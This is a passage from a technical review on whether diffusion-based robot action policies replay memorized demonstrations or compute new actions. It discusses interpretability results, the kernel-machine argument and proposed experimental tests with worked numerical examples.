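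The share of general features in π0.5 was about four times as high with DROID as with LIBERO, which fits He and colleagues' view that memorization occurs when data are sparse. Swann and colleagues also report that activating some memorized features forces the policy into task-specific action sequences. Of their findings, this one best supports the idea that the policy stores action chunks, although a sequence can be specific to a task without copying any one recording.

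The counts themselves are weaker evidence, partly because the classifier has only two labels. It labels any feature that isn't general as memorized, including one that responds consistently to a rare object. If a soup can appears in one of 40 equally common tasks, a feature for soup cans is active in 2.5% of demonstrations, whereas general features are usually active in 20% to 90%. The classifier could easily label that feature memorized even if it responded to soup cans in any kitchen. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) divides general features into those that describe the current situation and those that predict what comes next, but it keeps a single memorized category.

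Even if a network doesn't memorize demonstrations, a sparse autoencoder could produce features that are each tied to a single one. Suppose a network represents the cup's position as a continuous quantity, and people have demonstrated grasps at 30 positions. The autoencoder has to describe each scene with a few features, so it might divide the table into 30 small regions and assign a feature to each. Every feature would then be active in only one demonstration, even though the network computed its grasp from the exact position.

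Even a feature that responds to only one demonstration may be part of the lookup table's key and not its value. It may show that the model has matched the scene to a particular recording without showing what the model does next. This is a particular concern for the π0.5 counts because they come from the backbone, which doesn't generate the actions. Researchers could test whether such a feature is connected to a stored chunk by switching it on in a different scene and measuring how closely the output matches the chunk from its demonstration.

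Conversely, a general feature that is active during every grasp could be part of a rule for grasping, or it could help a lookup table find action chunks recorded at the same stage of the task.

Autoencoders can also miss what matters for behaviour. Grant and colleagues trained some on activations averaged over all 50 action positions in π0.5's chunk. The autoencoders reproduced over 95% of the variance, but putting the reconstructed activations back into the model cut its success rate from about 90% to 3%.

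### Removing and amplifying features

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested what features do by removing them one at a time from π0.5. Removing any of the most active features from the action expert cut the success rate from about 96% to almost zero, while removing one from the backbone left it at 94% or higher. Removing a random feature from the action expert left the success rate between 73% and 96%.

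Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the action expert's direct control over the chunk. The expert also runs at every denoising step, so an edit that stays in place acts repeatedly, which may contribute to the difference.

If one feature stored the movement from one demonstration, removing it should cause failures mainly in scenes like that demonstration. Jin and colleagues found that removing a feature selected for one task reduced success on other tasks by nearly the same amount. This favours computation shared across many tasks over separate storage for each demonstration. But the evidence is limited, because highly active features are the most likely to be shared, and a lookup table would also need some shared computation to turn what it retrieves into a movement.

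Memorization can be more localized in image generators. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off a small number of neurons is often enough to stop a prompt from reproducing a training picture exactly. Stopping copies that share only a picture's general template often requires switching off more neurons. For some prompts, the memorization was spread across many neurons in several layers, and switching off a substantial number of them didn't remove it.

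A similar experiment on a small diffusion policy would look for neurons that matter for one demonstration, switch them off, and check whether the policy loses that movement but keeps the rest. This would resemble deleting the demonstration, but without retraining. If the policy then switched to the next nearest demonstration, that would be evidence that it stores chunks of demonstrated actions. Failing to find such neurons would be little evidence against memorization, because image generators can memorize a picture without confining it to a few neurons. A policy that has memorized all of its demonstrations might also use the same neurons for many of them.

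Amplifying features can provide evidence that a policy has learned variables. Jin and colleagues scaled features in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert while the robot moved a bowl. Increasing one feature's strength by half raised the bowl's highest point by an average of 6.1 cm, and the robot completed all 30 trials. On a different task, amplifying another feature raised it by 7.2 cm, and the robot completed all 20 trials. They had picked the first feature at random, so features that work as useful controls may not be especially rare.

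A higher lift that still completes the task looks more like a change in a motion variable than a jump to an unrelated recording. But Jin and colleagues didn't compare the new paths with the recorded ones, so it could also be a shift towards demonstrations in which someone lifted the bowl higher. Alternatively, the feature may modify a chunk after earlier layers have retrieved it. The policy could then normally replay its demonstrations and still respond smoothly to an edit.

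Earlier work on steering raises the same question. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons whose outputs correspond to words such as "slow" or "up". In simulation, activating neurons for "fast" moved OpenVLA's gripper 28% further on average than activating neurons for "slow". They also fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0, on 75 demonstrations of a robot carrying a toy penguin at various heights. Activating neurons for "low" produced the lowest paths, but activating neurons for "high" made little difference.

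The penguin result could mean that the model learned a height variable, but it could also mean that the model favored the lower demonstrations, since the training data already contained low paths. Both models output actions as tokens, so the work doesn't test diffusion policies, which produce an action chunk by removing noise from it.

### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues extended activation patching from single moments to entire episodes. They recorded a model's activations while it completed one task, then gave it a different scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. The override rate measures how often the resulting action was closer to the recorded task's action than to the current task's, excluding near-ties. Injecting random activations of the same size into π0.5 gave a rate of about 50%, as expected by chance.

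| Model | How it generates actions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Flow | 99.8% |
| π0.5 | Flow | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 96.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Diffusion or flow | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | Flow | 52.1% |

X-VLA's figure is less impressive than it looks because 60% of its steps were near-ties. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. If so, the models would be replaying movements, much as the lookup hypothesis predicts.

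However, the π0.5 result would be expected even if the model computed every action from scratch. The researchers overwrote the outputs of layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions in the chunk. If only a simple readout follows the last layer, as in most transformers, the injected activations determine the velocity regardless of the camera images. The model had computed the movement before the researchers recorded those activations, so injecting them reproduces that movement and bypasses the calculation.

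Other results fit this explanation. Cutting the fine-tuning data tenfold did not change the override rate. In SmolVLA, the intervention replaced only part of what each layer passes on, so information about the current scene could still get through, and the override rate was far lower. The random activations rule out the possibility that any large disturbance triggers the recorded task, but they leave this explanation open because they contain no recorded movement to repeat.

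Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a real robot arm with a fine-tuned π0.5. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, but never did so without an injection. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Here they also reused the recording's starting noise, which left even less for the current scene to influence.

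The unmodified policy went to the displaced object in this test, which is more informative. The farther the object was from the nearest position in the demonstrations, the more strongly this counts against replay. If the demonstrations covered that area, a lookup table could have reached the object too.

When an injection is made earlier in the network, more of the computation happens after it. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to the activations in layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 when they added a random direction. The action expert still had to produce a movement that suited the scene, so the added direction selected the task but not the motion. That direction could be a goal variable in a learned rule or part of the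 key in a lookup table.

According to a summary by Grant and colleagues, Li found that π0 maps the names of objects to the places where they stood in the demonstrations. This points more strongly to stored movements, because a policy that located objects by sight would not need such a link. Li also mixed the internal text representations of two tasks, and π0 chained their behaviours into a new task. A lookup table of short chunks could do the same by returning chunks from one task and then the other.

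### When the observation fixes the action

Patching can also show where information about the scene enters the action expert. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that in three models it enters mainly through a narrow band of middle to late layers. When the action expert could read only 3 of 36 layers, the success rate was 46.7%, compared with 46.9% for the full model, over 3,000 episodes. A few layers therefore carry nearly all the information the action expert needs, but the result doesn't show whether the action expert uses it to look up stored action chunks or to compute new ones.

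It would also help to know when during denoising the observation stops affecting the action. Chi and colleagues' policy receives the encoded observation at every step, but some steps may depend on it more than others.

The earlier example with two demonstrations shows what a test might reveal. The stored actions are −1 at observation 0 and +1 at observation 1. Suppose a researcher changes the observation from 0.4 to 0.6 partway through denoising, when the noisy action is −0.3. The table shows how the estimate of the clean action changes for a kernel with bandwidth 0.5, a network that switches sharply between the stored actions, and a network whose output changes linearly with the observation.

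| Noise level σ | Kernel | Sharp switch | Linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.46 to −0.10 | −1 to +1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.89 to −0.76 | −1 to +1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.00 to −1.00 | −1 to +1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

With the kernel, the new observation has almost no effect once the noise is low. The sampler stays at −1 even though the new observation favours +1, because it has already settled on a stored action. The sharp switch and the linear network both respond to the new observation until the end of sampling, so a late effect wouldn't rule out lookup. The size of the change would distinguish the two networks, since the sharp switch jumps to the other stored action while the linear network moves to an action that nobody recorded.

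Lei and colleagues describe a similar commitment in theory. When the recorded actions for an observation differ between simulation and the real world, their ideal denoiser starts near an average of the two domains and settles on one as the noise falls. In their small network, giving the target examples less weight during training made the outputs noisier. They attribute this to the source examples having more influence early in denoising, but they infer that influence from the final outputs.

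Pan and colleagues' trained two-step robot policy completed half of its attempts at Tool Hang using only its first guess. This is indirect evidence that the observation largely settles the action at the start, which could happen whether the network retrieves a stored chunk or computes a new one. Researchers could test both when a standard diffusion policy chooses an action and whether it copies by changing the observation partway through denoising and comparing each result with the recorded chunks.

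## What results would count against the lookup explanation

The claim that a diffusion policy is a lookup table is testable only if it rules out some results in advance. With a loose enough definition of "lookup", the claim is compatible with almost any result. For example, if any weighted sum over the training examples counts as lookup, there is a mathematical argument that every network trained in the usual way is a lookup table, even one that has learned the correct rule.

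### The kernel-machine argument

A kernel machine stores its training examples and computes its output for a new query as a weighted sum over them, usually giving more weight to similar ones. Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that neural networks do nearly the same thing.

The proof follows training one small step at a time. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the total loss. That loss is a sum over the training examples, so each example gives the parameters its own push. A push from example i also changes the output for a new input x if the two outputs depend on the same parameters. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

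y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) · K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Here y₀ is the output before training, and ∇y(x) lists how much the output at x would change with each parameter. The kernel K is large if the two outputs responded to the parameters in similar ways throughout training. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of how strongly the loss on example i pushed the output for that example up or down. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples".

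The theorem requires a differentiable model and infinitely small training steps, but later work has relaxed the second condition. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version for steps of ordinary size, with an error term that depends on the sum of squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for classifiers. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) covers random batches and common optimizers such as Adam, though its result describes the average output over many training runs and assumes smooth networks.

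Guo and colleagues also apply the formula to diffusion models, where the network's noise estimate becomes a weighted sum over training examples and noise levels. They expect nearby noise levels to contribute most. They describe prediction in general as "kernel-weighted retrieval and aggregation" of stored features. If fitting this description made a policy a lookup table, ACT and GR00T would be lookup tables too, and the contrast He and colleagues found between them and the diffusion policy would disappear.

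### Why a weighted sum isn't enough

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are fixed once training ends, but Domingos acknowledges that in his formula they depend on the query x. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence difficult to interpret, and point out that the coefficients can be negative. If one could choose new coefficients for each query, almost any function would fit the formula. The theorem does specify the coefficients, but they come from the whole history of training, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the network copies demonstrated actions.

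Linear regression, for which Courtois and colleagues show that the formula is exact, makes the problem clear. Suppose a model predicts how far to reach as y = w₀ + w₁x, where x is the cup's position, and it trains from zero on demonstrations at 0 cm and 10 cm until it fits both. It learns y = x. Its gradient is (1, x), so the similarity between two positions is 1 + x·xᵢ. With the training history collected into one coefficient per demonstration, its output for a cup at 12 cm is

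−0.1 × (1 + 12 × 0) + 0.1 × (1 + 12 × 10) = 12

This reach is a weighted sum of the two stored reaches, with weights of −0.2 and 1.2, but the model also follows a rule that works beyond both demonstrations. A blend like the one Pari and colleagues used could never get past 10 cm, because its weights are all positive and add up to one.

In a less trivial example, Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 128 zeros and ones to report, at each place, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. One design, if wide enough, learned the correct algorithm. After training on strings with ten ones, it had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on strings with twenty. A version with many more parameters learned an imperfect solution, and its error rose from about 10⁻³ on strings with ten ones to 10⁻² on strings with twenty. The theorem's smoothness condition excludes these networks because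 their activation functions have sharp corners, so they illustrate the point less strictly than the linear model does. Gradient descent can evidently produce both a general algorithm and something closer to interpolation, and a formula that describes everything it produces can't distinguish them.

### What the lookup claim has to specify

For the lookup hypothesis to say more than the kernel formula, a few examples must carry nearly all the weight, and the output must stay close to one of them. For a blend with positive weights wᵢ that add up to one, the effective number of examples is

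N = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

Weights of 0.98 and 0.02 give an N of 1.04, which is effectively replay. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.92, and equal weights on 500 neighbours give 500. The second condition matters because the coefficients in Domingos's formula multiply similarities rather than stored actions, so one example could dominate the sum even if the output differed from that example's action.

A test of the lookup explanation also has to limit the choice of key. Mishra and Manchester note that, with a suitable representation of observations, their kernel policy could in theory generalize from one observation to another in arbitrarily complex ways. Someone who chooses the key after seeing the robot's movements can therefore explain why any demonstration was retrieved. A fairer test would fit the key on half of the test positions and use it to predict which chunk the policy will return on the other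 half.

A defender of the lookup explanation could also attribute any smooth result to dense data, since He et al. accept that diffusion models may interpolate where examples are locally dense. To prevent this, researchers would need to state beforehand how far apart demonstrations must be for copying to occur. They could then train separate policies on cup positions spaced 2, 5 and 10 cm apart and run the same tests on each.

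### Predicting outputs and explaining causes

A retrieval account can be useful even if it leaves out how the network works, because it makes predictions from the demonstrations alone. If a policy has 30 demonstrations of a grasp and each run starts from the same pose, the account predicts that the first chunk of actions will be one of 30 possibilities, whatever the camera shows. It also predicts a kind of failure in which the robot sees an unfamiliar image and moves smoothly and competently towards the wrong place.

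A mechanistic account is much harder to obtain. It identifies the internal variables that cause the action, and it should predict the effect of changing one of them. Such an account matters most when a policy needs repair, because two networks with the same outputs can need different fixes.

Suppose a policy's image encoder rounds the cup's position to the nearest demonstrated one, and the rest of the network computes a grasp for the rounded position. If the demonstrations had cups at 0 cm and 10 cm, the gripper would go to 0 cm for a cup at 4 cm. No test of outputs alone at ordinary cup positions could distinguish this policy from one that replays stored chunks. But if a researcher set the network's internal estimate of the cup's position to 4 cm, the gripper would go to 4 cm. Judged by its outputs, the policy is a lookup table, even though it computes each grasp internally. Knowing how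 the outputs behave is enough to decide whether to trust the robot with a cup at 4 cm, but someone trying to improve the policy would also want to know that the encoder is the problem.

Courtois and colleagues found a simple case in which both kinds of description work. They trained a network to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points within 0.5 of its centre. The network appeared to learn a sensible rule, a boundary at a radius of about 0.75. Its kernel also gave a reasonable account in terms of examples, since the training points it ranked as most similar to a new point were mostly the ones closest to that point. A policy can therefore contain a rule and still produce outputs that a retrieval account predicts well, so evidence for one description doesn't rule out the other.

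### A sweep of cup positions

The simplest test of outputs is to move a cup in small steps from one demonstrated position to the next and record the first chunk the policy predicts at each step. The table shows the expected results for demonstrations at 0 cm and 10 cm. Each cell gives the reach error in centimetres, then the similarity score. Both blends use Pari and colleagues' formula, with one unit of latent distance per centimetre for the sharp blend and 0.3 for the moderate blend. As before, the scores assume that the whole path shifts in proportion to the reach.

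| Cup | Replay | Sharp blend | Moderate blend | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.0 / 1.00 | 0.0 / 1.00 | 0.5 / 0.95 | 0.0 / 1.00 |
| 1 cm | 1.0 / 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.00 | 0.2 / 0.92 | 0.0 / 0.90 |
| 2 cm | 2.0 / 1.00 | 2.0 / 1.00 | 0.6 / 0.86 | 0.0 / 0.80 |
| 3 cm | 3.0 / 1.00 | 2.8 / 0.98 | 0.7 / 0.77 | 0.0 / 0.70 |
| 4 cm | 4.0 / 1.00 | 2.8 / 0.88 | 0.5 / 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.60 |
| 5 cm | 5.0 / 1.00 | 0.0 / 0.50 | 0.0 / 0.50 | 0.0 / 0.50 |

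The values for 6 to 10 cm mirror those for 4 to 0 cm. The average scores over all 11 positions are 1.00 for replay, 0.93 for the sharp blend, 0.80 for the moderate blend and 0.77 for computation.

The shape of the curve is more informative than these averages. On a graph of the gripper's target against the cup's position, replay produces a step, and computation produces a straight line with a slope of 1. The blends produce S-shaped curves, with a midpoint slope of 5 for the sharp blend and 1.5 for the moderate one. With test positions a centimetre apart, the sharp blend could look like a step, so adding positions every millimetre around the place where the output changes would help. That place may not be 5 cm, because distances in the policy's latent space don't necessarily match distances on the table.

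A ramp with a slope near 1 in the individual outputs would be strong evidence against replay. A ramp in the average alone would not be, because a random choice between the 0 cm and 10 cm chunks can also average 4 cm.

The sweep is much worse at distinguishing a moderate blend from computation, because the targets the two produce never differ by more than about 7 mm. Extending the sweep to a cup at 12 cm helps, because both blends still stop short of 10 cm.

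Guo and colleagues suggest another way to look for a step. They trained small networks to reproduce a smooth wave and a square wave, then compared the gradients for different inputs. Nearby inputs had similar gradients for the smooth wave but could have very different ones near a jump in the square wave. One could make the same comparison for a policy's first predicted chunk as the cup moves. A sudden drop in gradient similarity where the output switches would be evidence of a step. However, a learned rule can also have a sharp boundary, such as one between grasping from the left and from the right.

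### A sweep inside the network

Researchers can run a similar sweep by patching the internal variable that represents the cup's position. The camera would keep showing a cup at 4 cm while they set the variable to values from 0 to 12 cm in 1 cm steps.

As with a single edit, the gripper's target should jump if the policy uses a table of stored chunks and follow the variable if the policy computes the target. Continuing the edits to 12 cm could also distinguish computation from blending, because blending can't produce a target beyond 10 cm.

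Comparing the policy's actions when someone moves the real cup with its actions when someone edits the encoder's output directly would show where any sudden change comes from. If the encoder rounds the cup's position, the actions would jump when the cup moves but change gradually when the output is edited. A table of stored action chunks would produce jumps in both tests.

The result at 12 cm would be informative mainly if the gripper followed the edit. Even a network that computes its actions might not follow it, because the edited activations could be unlike anything its later layers received in training.

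### Relabelling one demonstration

A researcher can relabel a demonstration by keeping all its images (the keys), changing its recorded actions (the values) and retraining the policy. This makes it easier to trace where an output comes from than deleting the demonstration, which removes both the images and the actions. Tracing is easier still if the changed actions include a movement found in no other demonstration.

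Suppose people have demonstrated grasps of cups at −10, 0, 10 and 20 cm along a line. The researcher shifts every action in the 10 cm demonstration 3 cm to the left, at right angles to that line, and retrains the policy. The table shows how far left the policy would reach. "Blending" means the moderate blend from the sweep, and "fitted rule" means the straight line that best fits all four demonstrations.

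| Policy | Cup at 4 cm | Cup at 6 cm | Cup at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Blending | 1.0 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.7 cm |
| Fitted rule | 0.7 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Rule with a memorized exception | about 0 cm | about 0 cm | 3 cm |

The last row matters because a large network could learn the general rule and still memorize the one demonstration that breaks it. At 10 cm, such a network looks just like a lookup table. At 6 cm, it follows the general rule, while replay still applies the full 3 cm shift, even though nobody recorded that shift for a cup there.

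Testing several cup positions between 5 and 10 cm would show how the shift spreads. If the policy replays demonstrations, the shift would stay at 3 cm until the cup enters another demonstration's region, then vanish. If the policy blends them, the shift would fade gradually. A network that had memorized an exception might also produce a shift that fades over a centimetre or two, so a fading shift would be harder to interpret than a constant one.

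Adding a distinctive movement to the altered demonstration would work even better than a shift. If the demonstration included a small loop on the way to the cup, replay would reproduce the loop at full size for nearby cups, whereas a blend would shrink it. A full-sized loop at 6 cm would be very hard to explain without copying. If the full-sized loop appeared at 10 cm but not at 6 cm, that would count heavily against replay.

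As with deletion, researchers would need to train the policy several times with and without the altered actions, particularly because retraining on them could also change the key.

### Scenes that need a missing chunk

A policy that succeeds when no stored chunk could succeed must be doing something other than replay. It is hard to prove that no stored chunk could succeed, but in a simulator a researcher could save the state of the scene, try every stored chunk from that state, and check whether any brings the gripper close enough to the object. If none does and the policy's own chunk does, the policy did not use replay for that decision, however it measures similarity. To rule out blending as well, the researcher would need a scene that requires an action outside the range of all positive weighted averages of the stored actions, like the one with the cup at 12 cm.

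This test depends on the format of the actions. If a chunk contains target positions on the table, replaying the 10 cm chunk always sends the gripper to 10 cm. If it contains movements relative to the gripper, a robot that starts 2 cm further along ends up at 12 cm when it replays the same chunk. The robot could then reach a new place even though the policy produced no new action values. Mishra and Manchester used absolute positions in their benchmarks, which avoids this problem.

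One of their experiments comes close to testing for missing chunks. They trained a diffusion policy on only the parts of the Push-T demonstrations in which the block was on the left half of the screen. It scored 0.36, while one trained on the whole dataset scored 0.90 in another of their experiments. A policy that had learned how to push relative to the block's position should have done much better when the block was on the right half.

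The drop is weak evidence for a lookup table. A lookup table would produce it, but so could a policy that had learned a rule, because neural networks often compute accurate outputs within the range of their training data and poor ones outside it. Success with missing chunks would count strongly against replay, but failure is compatible with all three accounts. Mishra and Manchester raised the score to 0.58 by combining the policy, without retraining it, with a closed-form policy built from the right-hand demonstrations. The recorded actions for the right half therefore helped, and the trained policy had not been able to generate them on its own.

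### Controls

These tests need baselines whose mechanism is known. A researcher could run all of them on a nearest-neighbour policy, which can only copy demonstrated actions, and on an explicit interpolator, which blends them. Mishra and Manchester's closed-form policy is convenient because changing its smoothing settings moves it gradually from copying to blending. If the tests gave similar results for the copying and blending versions, they couldn't show which of the two a diffusion policy resembles. In simulation, the baselines could use the cup's true position, so that a poor image representation wouldn't hide how they choose actions.

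Researchers also need to know how much the output varies when the cup stays in the same position. For each position, they could draw many chunks from different starting noise, then repeat this with policies retrained from different random seeds. If the reach typically varies by 5 mm, they can't distinguish a moderate blend from computation using a single output, since the two differ by at most 7 mm. Averaging 25 independent outputs would reduce the uncertainty to about 1 mm, but researchers would first need to check that the outputs form a single cluster.

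Action chunks and whole rollouts need separate scores, because a rollout's outcome may not reflect how the policy produced its chunks. A rollout can succeed even if the policy copied the first chunk from a demonstration, because later chunks can correct the motion using new camera images. It can also fail because the gripper slips after the policy has computed a series of chunks well.

Finally, a test that measures success needs a task that tolerates less error than replay would cause. Suppose demonstrations are a distance D apart along a line, and a grasp works if the gripper is within t of the right position. Without corrections, replaying the nearest demonstration succeeds at a fraction 2t/D of the positions, up to a maximum of 1. If the demonstrated cup positions are 10 cm apart and the gripper tolerates 5 cm of error on either side, replay would succeed everywhere, so a high success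 rate wouldn't count against the lookup explanation. With 1 cm of tolerance, replay would succeed at only 20% of positions, so a policy that grasped the cup at 90% of them on its first approach couldn't be replaying the nearest demonstration.

Benchmark tasks with closely spaced demonstrations, such as Can, may tolerate too much error to test the lookup explanation. Insertion tasks such as Tool Hang are better candidates because small departures from a stored movement are more likely to affect success. Pan and colleagues found that flow clearly outperformed regression on Tool Hang.
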